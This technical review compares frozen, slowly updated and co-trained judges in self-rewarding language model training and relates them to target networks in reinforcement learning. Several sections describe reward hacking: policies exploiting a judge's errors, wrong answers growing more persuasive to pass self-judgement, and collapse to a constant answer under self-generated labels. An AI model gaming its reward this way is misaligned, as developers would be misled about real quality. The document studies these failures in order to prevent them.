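# Frozen, Slowly Updated and Co-Trained Judges in Self-Rewarding Language Model Training, and What Target Networks Teach About Them

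## Self-rewarding training and the choice of judge

In self-rewarding training, a language model learns from the grades it gives its own answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge made from the same model scores them, and a training step makes the better-scored answers more likely. Developers then repeat the cycle with the improved model. The method is attractive because people only have to write and rank a small starting set of examples, and the model produces most of the training data after that.

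The model changes after each round of training, and the judge can either change with it or stay fixed. A judge frozen as an early copy of the model applies the same standard throughout, but it also keeps its mistakes, and each round gives the model more chances to produce answers that trigger them. A judge that changes with the model might improve, but it might also start to score highly whatever the model writes. It is therefore unclear whether freezing the judge stabilises training or only delays the point at which its scores diverge from human judgement or the facts. Reinforcement learning met a similar problem earlier and addressed it with target networks, delayed copies of a network that supply its learning targets, so that field is a natural place to look for guidance.

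### Learning from pairs of answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The policy is the model being trained, and πθ(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x, where θ stands for the model's weights. Each record used in preference training contains a prompt x, an answer y⁺ that a rater preferred, and an answer y⁻ that the rater liked less.

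The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to these pairs, then trains the policy to produce high-reward answers, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate model. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden quality r(x,y) and a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)). Two equally good answers each win half the time, and an answer whose quality is 2 units higher wins about 88% of the time.

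The policy that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form: it is proportional to πref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), where πref is the reference policy, the model from which the penalty measures distance, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / πref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x.

That last term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the DPO loss:

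L(θ) = −E [ log σ( β log( πθ(y⁺|x) / πref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( πθ(y⁻|x) / πref(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

Here E is the average over all pairs in the dataset. Each logarithm measures how much more probable an answer is under the policy than under the reference policy, and the loss falls as the logarithm for the preferred answer increases relative to the one for the rejected answer. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, both logarithms are initially zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of y⁺ and halving that of y⁻ lowers the loss to about 0.63.

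The gradient raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, scaled by a weight between 0 and 1 that is largest when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues had human raters in mind, but the formula doesn't depend on who ranked the pair, so it applies equally to labels from a language model.

### One round of the loop

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) uses the policy to judge its own responses. The researchers started with Meta's Llama 2 70B and two seed sets from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The instruction set has 3,200 highly ranked prompt-response pairs, and the judging set has 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. To build the judging set, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the instruction set, had it write justifications and scores, and kept those whose ranking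 agreed with the human ranking. Fine-tuning on both sets produced the first working model, M1.

1. A separate model that never changes, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts after seeing eight examples.
2. M1 samples four candidate answers to each prompt.
3. M1 grades each candidate under a judging prompt with an additive scale from 0 to 5. An answer earns a point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, a third for answering its basic elements usefully, a fourth for a direct and well-organised reply in the voice of an AI assistant, and a fifth for expert quality with nothing superfluous. M1 writes a short justification before the total. Because the scores vary from one sampling to the next, the researchers take three and average them.
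4. The highest-scoring candidate becomes y⁺ and the lowest-scoring becomes y⁻. If the two scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair.
5. DPO on the resulting pairs turns M1 into M2.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs. In the second, M2 both wrote and graded the answers, which produced 6,942 pairs and the final model, M3. The researchers reported that the answers improved and that the model's grades agreed better with human rankings.

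The self-rewarding loop still relied on outside judgments. The judging examples had been filtered using human rankings, and another model, Claude 2, compared checkpoints every 200 steps to help decide when to stop training. Two rounds of DPO under these conditions provide little evidence of what would happen over twenty rounds without those outside judgments.

### How the judge's weights move

Write φ for the judge's weights and θ for the policy's. The designs in use differ in how φ follows θ.

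| Judge | Update rule | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | φ stays at φ₀, an early snapshot | Frozen |
| Periodic copy | φ becomes θ every C rounds and stays put in between | Slowly updated |
| Moving average | φ becomes ρφ + (1−ρ)θ at every update | Slowly updated |
| Current policy | φ = θ | Co-trained |
| Trained judge | φ also learns from a judging objective of its own | Co-trained |

All the judges except the trained one differ only in how quickly they follow the policy. A moving-average judge with ρ = 1 stays frozen, and one with ρ = 0 is the current policy. In between, the judge is a blend of past policies in which older ones count for less. At ρ = 0.99, a snapshot's influence halves about every 69 updates. Periodic copying covers the same range, from C = 1 (the current policy) to a C longer than the run (a frozen judge).

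Yuan and colleagues use C = 1. Their judge is the current policy at the start of a round, but the labels stay fixed while DPO runs, so by the end of the round the policy differs from the model that graded its answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) ties the judge much more closely to the current policy by using an answer's log-probability under that policy as the reward, with no judging prompt.

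Frozen self-judges are also common. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts the method of Yuan and colleagues as a baseline, with a frozen copy of the base model as the judge. *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a method for open-ended questions such as medical ones, starts the policy, the judge and a writer of grading criteria from the same model and trains only the policy. The criteria still change because the frozen writer drafts new ones from the policy's latest answers, so frozen weights do not guarantee a fixed standard. What a judge rewards also depends heavily on its instructions. Yuan and colleagues found that the same model matched the human ordering of 65.1% of answer pairs under the additive prompt but only 26.6% under a multiple-choice prompt.

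The clearest example of a moving-average judge is the second method that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose for mathematical reasoning in *Co-rewarding*. A slowly updated teacher answers each question several times, its most frequent answer becomes the label, and the policy earns a reward for matching it. The teacher is a judge only in a broad sense, because it supplies the training signal without reading the policy's answer. The share of old weights that the teacher keeps at each update rises over training and reaches 1 at the last step, when the teacher is frozen.

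*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a training objective for judging. The model grades each answer 11 times, and for each prompt the method selects the answer whose grades vary most. The model then compares the judgements of that answer in pairs, and the best and worst become a DPO pair, as the best and worst answers do. The same weights answer, grade and compare, so φ = θ still holds, but θ is now trained on judgements as well as answers. The experiment trained the judge this way only in the first two of its four rounds.

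### The judge and the reference policy

The judge and the reference policy have different roles in the DPO loss, though both are often older copies of the model. The judge determines which answer is y⁺ and which is y⁻. The reference policy affects the gradient only through a weight between 0 and 1. Changing the reference policy can therefore strengthen or weaken the gradient from a given pair but cannot reverse its direction, whereas a wrong verdict from the judge does reverse it.

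The judge and the reference model can be updated independently. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) updated the reference while training on fixed sets of preference pairs, with no judge in the loop. They tried both a moving average, which blends the model being trained into the reference at every step, and a full copy of that model at intervals, and found less over-optimisation than with a fixed reference. In their tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the moving average did best when the model being trained made up 50–60% of each new blend. That is a fast update, since at 50% the original reference accounts for about a thousandth of the blend after ten steps.

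In iterative DPO, developers repeat DPO on fresh pairs and usually reset the reference to the last round's policy. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that this can carry errors forward, because a policy already distorted by noisy preferences becomes the next round's reference. This need not contradict Gorbatovski and colleagues, whose pairs did not come from the policy as it trained. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) ran iterative DPO with the last round's model as the reference and, separately, with the initial model. But the second setup also restarted the policy from the initial model each round, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reference.

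Co-rewarding has a similar problem. To save memory, it also uses its slowly updated teacher as the reference policy, so if training is stable, either role could be the reason.

### Three ways for the loop to go wrong

Judge drift is a change over rounds in what the judge rewards, away from the standard its designers intended. To see any change in the judge, one has to hold the answers still. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* did this by having each round's judge grade responses from the unchanged seed model. The average grade rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds of judge training, though the model behind the responses had not changed. A uniform rise would do no damage by itself, because DPO uses only the order of the grades. The trouble begins when the order changes, or when grades crowd against the top of the scale. (The term has a second use: in *PromptOps* (2026), "judge drift" means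 that a fixed judge loses agreement with people because the cases it sees have changed.)

Over-optimisation, which means training against a judge past the point where higher scores go with better answers, can happen even when the judge is frozen. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker, frozen Gemini model as judge. The reward kept climbing while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts tracked the correct answers less and less. Since the judge was frozen, the change came from the answers, which by then contained many more of the errors that this judge misses.

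Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, reports a starker case on grade-school arithmetic. With a frozen judge of 3 billion parameters and a policy of half a billion, the share of held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91 over 150 steps, while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Wang reasonably declines to call this over-optimisation in the strict sense, because training on the judge's scores never improved accuracy in the first place. The policy may also have been too small to learn much in 150 steps, since rewarding it for correct answers brought no detectable gain either. In another run, a stronger judge accepted an answer from a larger policy in which every step was right until the final sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

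Stagnation is the loss of contrast between answers. If y⁺ and y⁻ are nearly the same, the pair provides little training signal, however good the judge is. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the standard loop for four rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and scored the pairs with an outside model, GPT-4o-mini. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two grew more alike. The researchers also prove that the difference between the two gradient terms in DPO is at most a constant times the distance between those representations, and conclude that learning stops as the distance approaches zero. The constant depends on the pair, so the theorem alone does not establish this conclusion, but the shrinking score gap supports it.

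Methods that score a whole group of answers also lose contrast between their scores. *EvoRS* (2026) compared answers from before and after 120 training steps under the same checklist scoring and found that the share of prompts whose answers all received the same score rose from 0.188 to 0.531. Such prompts contribute nothing to an algorithm that learns from score differences within the group.

### What a rising score hides

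Developers who run the loop see one number without any extra work, the average score that the judge gives to the policy's answers. Call it S(θ,φ). If a round changes the policy to θ′ and the judge to φ′, the rise in the score splits into two parts:

S(θ′,φ′) − S(θ,φ) = [ S(θ′,φ) − S(θ,φ) ] + [ S(θ′,φ′) − S(θ′,φ) ]

The first bracket compares new answers with old ones under the old judge, and the second compares the new judge with the old one on the same answers. If the judge has only become more lenient, the total rises through the second bracket. Freezing the judge sets the second bracket to zero, but the first still mixes real improvement with answers that only look better. The average score can also hide stagnation, because it can rise toward the top of the scale while the gap between the best and worst candidates shrinks.

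In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), models from the Qwen3 family answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged their own answers without a key, and trained on the verdicts with DPO. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy against a hidden key stayed near 0.20. Zhou then rescored the answers with a frozen copy of the original judge. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after, although the number of wrong answers had barely changed. The wrong answers had therefore become more persuasive, and a more lenient judge cannot fully explain the higher pass rate. Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low. With reasoning allowed, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 0.09 to 0.13, so the 0.74 gap does not predict what would happen in an ordinary training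 run.

Telling the failures apart requires extra measurements. Grading one fixed set of answers with every round's judge shows whether the judge has changed, but only human labels or another outside signal can show whether it got worse. Checking new answers against such a signal reveals over-optimisation, and counting ties and measuring score gaps among the candidates reveals stagnation.

### Four positions

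Freezing the judge, as SERPO does, keeps it from drifting with the policy. Zhang and colleagues argue for updating it slowly, because a lagging copy can benefit from the policy's progress while being protected from its latest errors. Yuan and colleagues would let the judge change along with the policy, because a fixed judge limits how far the policy can improve. Zhou's results support the view that the loop needs a check independent of the answer, such as an answer key or a program run, because a judge that scores how plausible an answer looks will accept convincing errors however its weights are updated.

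## Target networks in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent that passes through a series of states, takes an action in each and collects rewards. In an Atari game, the state is the recent screen images, the actions are joystick moves and the reward is the change in score. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Many methods improve the policy using a value estimate, which predicts how much reward will follow an action. Like a self-trained judge, the value estimate supplies part of its own training signal. Target networks are meant to keep errors in that signal from growing.

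### Learning one value from another

Q(s,a) is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates Q from single steps of experience. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, the method computes a target

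y = r + γ · max Q(s′,a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. It then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way to the target:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α( y − Q(s,a) ).

Suppose the current estimate is 8, the reward is 1 and the best estimate in the next state is 10. With γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1, the target is 10.5 and the new estimate is 8.25.

Only the reward in this target comes from the environment. The rest is the method's own estimate of future reward, and learning from such a target is called bootstrapping. The maximum also tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high, a bias that *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) studies.

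Bootstrapping is safe when Q is a table with a separate entry for each state and action. If no entry is wrong by more than 10, exact targets computed from the table are wrong by at most 10γ, or 9.5 at γ = 0.95, so repeated updates shrink the error to zero. Most interesting problems have too many states for a table, so Q has to be a neural network instead. Changing the network's value for one state also changes its values for others. An update that raises Q(s,a) towards its target may therefore raise the values in s′ too, and with them the next target.

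The agent can correct such side effects if it visits s′ often enough and updates the value there. In off-policy learning it may not, because the data come from a different policy than the one whose values the method estimates. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of the best actions while the agent explores others. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto called the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad", since the three together can drive value estimates to infinity.

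Collecting data with the current policy helps, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1997 that a nonlinear value function can still diverge. *Learning to Play* (2026), an overview of reinforcement learning in games, describes a further difficulty with this approach, which is that the network also determines which data it will train on next.

### The delayed copy

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a deep Q-network (DQN) to play Atari games from the screen images. They kept two sets of weights. The online weights w change at every training step, and the target weights w̄ are an older copy that serves only to compute targets:

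y = r + γ · max Q(s′,a′; w̄).

Every C steps, the method overwrites w̄ with w. Between these updates, the targets do not change with w, so training reduces to ordinary regression on fixed targets. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the lagged copy with making the learning objective more stationary.

DQN had a second stabiliser, a replay buffer that stores past experience and supplies random samples from it. Mnih and colleagues tested DQN on five games with each component removed separately and with both removed. When replay was present, the target network improved the score in all five games. It was clearly less important than replay on Breakout, where the full system scored 317, against 241 without the target network, 10 without replay and 3 without either. It mattered more on Seaquest, where the score was 2,894 with both components, 823 without the target network and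 1,003 without replay.

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) introduced the moving-average version in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*. Their system controls simulated robots and vehicles through continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint. One network chooses the action and another estimates its value. Each has a target copy that follows it by the same moving-average rule as a slowly updated judge, with ρ close to 1.

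The researchers needed both copies to train the value network consistently without divergence. Without the target networks, learning was very poor in many of their environments. They acknowledged that the delay may slow learning, because new value information takes longer to spread, but found that the gain in stability greatly outweighed this in practice.

### A two-state example

These experiments show that a delayed copy can help a great deal, but not whether it removes the cause of divergence or only slows divergence down. A very small example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy is enough to distinguish the two, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses it to explain the problem.

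State 1 leads to state 2, and every reward is 0, so the true value of both states is 0. The value function has a single weight w. It assigns w to state 1 and 2w to state 2, and would be exactly right at w = 0. Let γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1, and suppose the data contain only updates to state 1. The target for state 1 is 0.95 × 2w = 1.9w, which gives

w ← w + 0.1(1.9w − w) = 1.09w.

Each update is meant to bring the value of state 1 closer to its target, but it also moves the value of state 2 twice as far, and the target moves with it. The weight grows about 5,500-fold in 100 steps.

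With a separate target weight w̄, the update becomes w ← 0.9w + 0.19w̄. While w̄ stays fixed, w settles towards 1.9w̄. If w starts equal to w̄, C steps multiply it by 1.9 − 0.9 × 0.9^C, which is 1.09 for C = 1 and almost exactly 1.9 for C = 100. Copying w into w̄ every 100 steps therefore multiplies the weight by 1.9¹⁰, or about 613, after ten copies.

| How the target weight moves | Growth of w in 1,000 steps | Steps for w to double, in the long run |
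|---|---|---|
| Always equal to w | about 2.7 × 10³⁷ | 8 |
| Copied every 10 steps | about 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 15 |
| Copied every 100 steps | about 613 | 108 |
| Moving average, ρ = 0.995 | about 108 | 168 |
| Never refreshed | 1.9 | never doubles |

The moving-average figure is for an average that uses the value of w from before each step. Lillicrap and colleagues use the value from after the step, which gives a figure of about 112.

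No update schedule makes the weight converge to the correct value of 0 in this example. Every complete refresh of the target multiplies the weight by 2γ = 1.9, and a longer delay only makes refreshes less frequent. Van Hasselt and colleagues also conclude that the weight still diverges with a target network, but more slowly. Freezing the target permanently stops the growth but leaves w at 1.9 times its starting value, so the size of the error depends on that value. A start at 0.01 ends at 0.019, which may be good enough, while a start at 10 ends at 19.

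Changing the data or the value function does help. If the agent updates both states as often as its policy visits them, the corrections at state 2 bring w to 0. Van Hasselt and colleagues also found that adding one trainable number, u, was enough in their run. They set the values of states 1 and 2 to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and trained u along with w. The values at first seemed to diverge, then came back down to 0.

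### When a target network does prevent divergence

A target network splits training into an inner loop, which fits the network to fixed targets, and an outer loop, which replaces the targets. The inner loop is ordinary regression and is usually stable. In the two-state example, the outer loop diverges because each complete refit multiplies the error by 1.9. The convergence theorems for target networks all require some condition that keeps the corresponding factor below 1.

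Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, work this out for a periodically copied target and a fixed policy whose values the network has to learn. Let w* be weights at which the expected update is zero. Let H be the curvature of the regression loss, which measures how strongly the update pulls w back when it strays, and J the response of the update to a change in the target weights. If the values are linear in a vector of features φ, then H = E[φφᵀ] and J = γE[φφ′ᵀ], where φ′ holds the features of the next state. A complete refit turns an error of w̄ − w* in the target weights into H⁻¹J(w̄ − w*), and the central assumption is

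F = sup ‖H⁻¹J‖ < 1.

The supremum runs over the region around w* in which the weights move. For a neural network, H and J are averages along the line from the weights to w*. In the two-state example, H = 1 and J = 1.9, so F = 1.9 and the assumption fails.

The theorem also needs independent samples, updates that have bounded variance and change no faster than in proportion to the weights (Lipschitz continuity), and curvature whose eigenvalues lie between positive bounds λmin and λmax. Take a fixed step size α below 2/(λmin + λmax), and let T = sup ‖I + α(J − H)‖, which bounds how much a single update can magnify the error when there is no target network. The error then contracts, on average and up to sampling noise, if the number k of steps between copies satisfies

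k > 1 + [ log(1 − F) − log(T + F) ] / log(1 − αλmin).

T can be greater than 1, in which case updates that might diverge without the target network converge with it. For F = 0.85, T = 1.5, α = 0.1 and λmin = 1, the formula gives k of at least 28. Because the step size is fixed, the weights end up in a neighbourhood of w* rather than exactly on it, and a smaller step size shrinks that neighbourhood.

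Fellows and colleagues checked the prediction on Baird's counterexample, a standard problem on which off-policy learning with a linear value function diverges even though the function can represent the correct values. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, training diverged with k = 1, 5 and 10, more slowly at the longer periods, and converged when k was 500 or more. Baird's problem and the two-state example both diverge without a target network, but a long delay between target updates fixes only Baird's problem.

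The theorem has two limitations. First, with k fixed, the benefit disappears if the step size decays to zero, because the network then moves less and less between copies and the target is never far out of date. Second, the repair that Fellows and colleagues propose for cases where F is too large can fail. They add a term to the update that vanishes when the network and its target agree, and prove that a suitable choice of this term always brings F below 1. In the two-state example, however, this requires a negative H, because the added term cannot change the difference J − H, which stays at 0.9, so any positive H is smaller than J. A negative H violates the theorem's assumption about curvature, and the inner loop then diverges.

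Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, change the solution as well as the path to it. They study linear values, Q(s,a) = x(s,a)ᵀw, and add a ridge penalty of strength η, which pulls the weights towards zero. For Q-learning their updates are

δ = r + γ · max x(s′,a′)ᵀw̄ − x(s,a)ᵀw,

w ← w + αₜ( δ x(s,a) − ηw ),

w̄ ← Γ₁( w̄ + βₜ( Γ₂(w) − w̄ ) ).

The projections Γ₁ and Γ₂ shorten any vector longer than R₁ or R₂ respectively, with R₁ slightly larger than R₂. Apart from these projections, the last line is the usual moving average. The step sizes αₜ and βₜ each have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, and Σ(βₜ/αₜ)ᵈ is finite for some d > 0. The last condition makes the target network update more and more slowly relative to the main network. That is why a target network can help here even with decaying step sizes, whereas it cannot in the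 analysis by Fellows and colleagues, which keeps k fixed.

The features must also be linearly independent, and the norm of the feature matrix must stay below a constant that depends on η and R₁. The data-collecting policy may change at every step, but it must vary smoothly with the value estimates, and each such policy must keep reaching every state and action. Under these conditions, w converges with probability 1 to the solution of the penalised problem. Unlike most earlier results for linear Q-learning, this one does not require the data-collecting policy to resemble the policy that the values describe.

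In the two-state example, the penalty changes the result of a complete refit from 1.9w̄ to 1.9w̄/(1 + η), so any η above 0.9 brings the factor below 1. The weight then goes to 0, which is correct in this example. In general, pulling weights towards zero biases the answer, although some bias can be worth accepting. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson computed the solution to another two-state problem for different mixes of data. Without a penalty, the error grew without limit as the share of one state approached about 0.71. A penalty of 0.01 still left a spike in the error, but at 0.02 and 0.03 the error stayed small.

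When estimating the values of a fixed policy, a large enough penalty is sufficient for convergence without a target network. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson could not show the same for Q-learning, because the best next action changes with the weights. Their tests on Baird's counterexample suggest that the target network is responsible for much of the stability. The methods with a target network converged there even without the penalty or projections, while the standard methods, which had no target network, diverged even with a mild penalty.

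Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, removed both the penalty and the projections. The maximum selects different actions as the weights change, so a different matrix can govern the error at each step. Lee requires that the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of these matrices can produce, be below 1 for complete refitting. If this condition holds, the step size is small enough, and the data cover every state and action, then linear Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to the exact solution when the copy period is long enough or the moving average slow enough. A separate condition covers copying at every step. Neither condition implies the other, and intermediate periods have no general guarantee, so lengthening a short period somewhat does not always help. *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (2026)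 replaces the single period with a weighted average over all periods, which gives a continuous scale between copying at every step and complete refitting.

### How often deep networks diverge

To see whether deep networks diverge in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate exceeded that limit.

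No run diverged to infinity. Estimates often rose above a million, then usually fell back to plausible sizes, as in the two-state example with the extra parameter. Soft divergence was common, occurring in 61% of the runs that used plain Q-learning without a target network.

Part of this comes from overestimation, and one variant in the experiment helps to separate the causes. It chooses the next action with the delayed copy but takes that action's value from the online network, which reduces overestimation without providing a stable target. Its rate of soft divergence was 33%, compared with about 10% for double Q-learning, which chooses the action with the online network and takes its value from the delayed copy. The difference is fairly direct evidence that delaying the target value reduces soft divergence, apart from any effect on overestimation.

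Other choices affected soft divergence at least as much. It occurred in 94% of the plain Q-learning runs that bootstrapped after a single reward, but in only 21% when the target added up ten observed rewards before using an estimate. Sampling experiences with large errors more often from the replay buffer raised the rate. At the strongest setting, it rose from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning, so a delayed copy did not fully protect against badly skewed data.

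Runs with unrealistic value estimates generally played worse, but some plain Q-learning runs played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that these estimates were all inflated but stayed in roughly the right order, which is all the agent needs to choose an action.

### How long to wait between copies

A target network slows convergence as well as divergence, so it slows training even where it isn't needed. With a penalty of η = 1 added to the two-state example, the weight shrinks by 1% a step without a target network, and after 1,000 steps it is less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value. If the weight is copied to a target network every 100 steps, it shrinks by only 5% per copy and is still at 60% of its starting value after 1,000 steps.

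Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, analyse this trade-off for a table of values. If Eₙ is the largest error in the table at the n-th copy, then on average

Eₙ₊₁ ≤ γEₙ + ηₙ.

Here ηₙ is the fitting error, not a penalty. It remains because the method has only a limited number of noisy samples to fit each target. Take γ = 0.95 and a constant fitting error of 1. Starting from an error of 100, the next copy is guaranteed to bring it to 96 or less, so crude fitting does no harm. At an error of 20 the bound stops improving, because multiplying by γ removes 1 and the fitting error adds it back. Further progress requires more accurate fitting, which means more steps between copies.

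The period should therefore grow during training. Weissmann and colleagues prove that growing it in proportion to γ^(−2n/3) removes a logarithmic factor from the number of samples needed with the best constant period. At γ = 0.95, the period doubles about every 20 copies. Co-rewarding's teacher also changes more slowly as training goes on, because it keeps more of its old weights at each update.

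They also ran experiments on a small grid world and, with a neural network, on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Runs with short update periods sometimes failed entirely. Runs with medium periods learned quickly and then stopped improving, while runs with long periods learned slowly but succeeded. Lengthening the period during training helped runs that started with short periods and did not hurt those that started with long ones. The theory explains how the best delay depends on noise, but it covers only tables, where updating one state does not change the others, so it does little to explain the divergence in the two-state example. In the grid world, ordinary Q-learning failed because a large constant step size caused severe overestimation early in training.

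### Doing without the target network

If the trouble lies in how the value function generalises from one state to another, fixing that directly should make the target network unnecessary. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) does this by combining a penalty on large weights with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network layer to a common mean and spread. The paper proves that the two together can make bootstrapped learning converge with off-policy data and a nonlinear network, without a target network or a replay buffer.

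Their analysis divides the possible instability into a part due to off-policy data and a part due to the network's nonlinearity. The off-policy part is harmless if, for every direction v in the space of weights,

γE[ (v·∇Q(x′)) (v·∇Q(x)) ] < E[ (v·∇Q(x))² ],

where x is a state and action, x′ is the next state and action, and ∇Q is the gradient of the value with respect to the weights. The left side measures how far an update at x moves its own target, and the right side how far it moves the value at x. In the two-state example the left side is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 and the right side is 1 (taking v = 1), so the condition fails.

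A crude version of normalisation shows why rescaling helps. Divide each state's feature by its own size, so that both features become 1 and both states have the value w. The left side drops to 0.95 and the update becomes w ← 0.995w. After 1,000 steps the weight is below 1% of its starting value, even without a delayed copy. However, the value function can no longer give the two states different values. That is harmless here because both true values are 0, and a real network has many features to tell states apart.

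The resulting algorithm, the parallelised Q-network (PQN), runs many copies of the environment at once and learns from the fresh experience. Gallici and colleagues report that it converged in Baird's counterexample, where versions without regularisation did not. On Atari it was competitive with Rainbow, a more elaborate descendant of DQN, and ran up to 50 times faster than traditional DQN without needing more experience. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on PQN with a new network architecture for Atari and also has no target network.

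Much of the factor of 50 comes from running the environments and the learning together on a graphics processor, which DQN's large replay buffer makes impractical, so the missing target network should not get all the credit. PQN's stability also has several sources. As *Hadamax Encoding* explains, PQN replaces DQN's one-step target with a blend of targets that can include many observed rewards, so it bootstraps less. In the Atari experiments of van Hasselt and colleagues, longer targets by themselves removed most of the soft divergence in plain Q-learning.

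An earlier method, DeepMellow (Kim, Asadi and colleagues, 2019), dropped the target network by replacing the maximum with the mellowmax function, log( (1/n) Σ exp(ωQᵢ) )/ω, which lies between the average of the n action values and the largest of them. For values of 0 and 1 with ω = 1, mellowmax gives 0.62 where the maximum gives 1. The lower target reduces overestimation, but it would make no difference in the two-state example, because each state has only one action. Mellowmax and the maximum are then equal, and w still grows by 9% a step.

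## The case for freezing the judge

A target network slows down a moving target. Advocates of a frozen judge would rather stop it altogether.

Advocates of freezing the judge mainly argue that it keeps policy training from making the judge drift. When the judge and the policy share weights, every update to the policy also changes the judge, even if nobody is training it to judge. For instance, an update that makes padded answers more likely may also make the judge more tolerant of padding, and the next round of labels then pushes the policy further toward padding. With a frozen judge, the policy can still exploit the judge's existing mistakes, as it did in Zhou's experiments, but training the policy cannot add new ones.

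A frozen judge also keeps scores comparable across rounds. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models for chemistry, freezes its judge partly for this reason, so that any gain must come from the policy adapting to the reward rather than from two models adapting to each other. It also argues that a shifting reward makes it harder to tell which outputs deserve credit. It does not test a judge that changes during training, but names moving averages and alternating updates as promising future work.

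The last argument applies to judges trained to grade. Answering and grading are different tasks, and training one set of weights on both may make it worse at each.

### Majority votes that move with the policy

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses voting as the judge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, answers each problem 32 times. As in Co-rewarding, the most common final answer becomes the label, and every attempt that matches it earns a reward of 1. Unlike in Co-rewarding, the votes come from the current policy, so the judge changes at every training step.

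On DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, the method at first worked about as well as training on the correct answers. Accuracy on three held-out contests roughly doubled, peaked after about 400–600 steps, and then collapsed. The peak came before the model had finished its first pass through the data, at 16 problems a step. As accuracy fell, the reward and the model's divergence from its starting point both jumped. By step 1,200 the model was answering every problem with "1", along with incoherent text.

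The reward explains why this can happen. Let p(a|x) be the probability that the policy ends with answer a on problem x. With enough votes, the label is the policy's most probable answer, so the expected reward is

max p(a|x), taken over all answers a.

This equals 1 whenever the policy always gives the same answer to x, whatever that answer is. If the label is instead a₀(x), the untrained model's majority answer, stored before training, the expected reward is p(a₀(x)|x). A policy that answers "1" to everything gets a perfect score under the moving labels, but under the stored labels it earns reward only on problems where the untrained model's majority answer was "1".

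Shafayat and colleagues compared labels computed once from the base model with labels updated during training. Training on the fixed labels stayed stable and reached comparable accuracy, so updating the labels added instability without a clear gain.

Stored labels are a stricter form of freezing than a frozen judge, though. Each label exists before the policy writes anything, so a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward unless it matches the label. A frozen judge reads new answers and could still reward a persuasive wrong one. The experiment shows that a changing standard can cause a collapse, but it doesn't show that a frozen judge would be safe.

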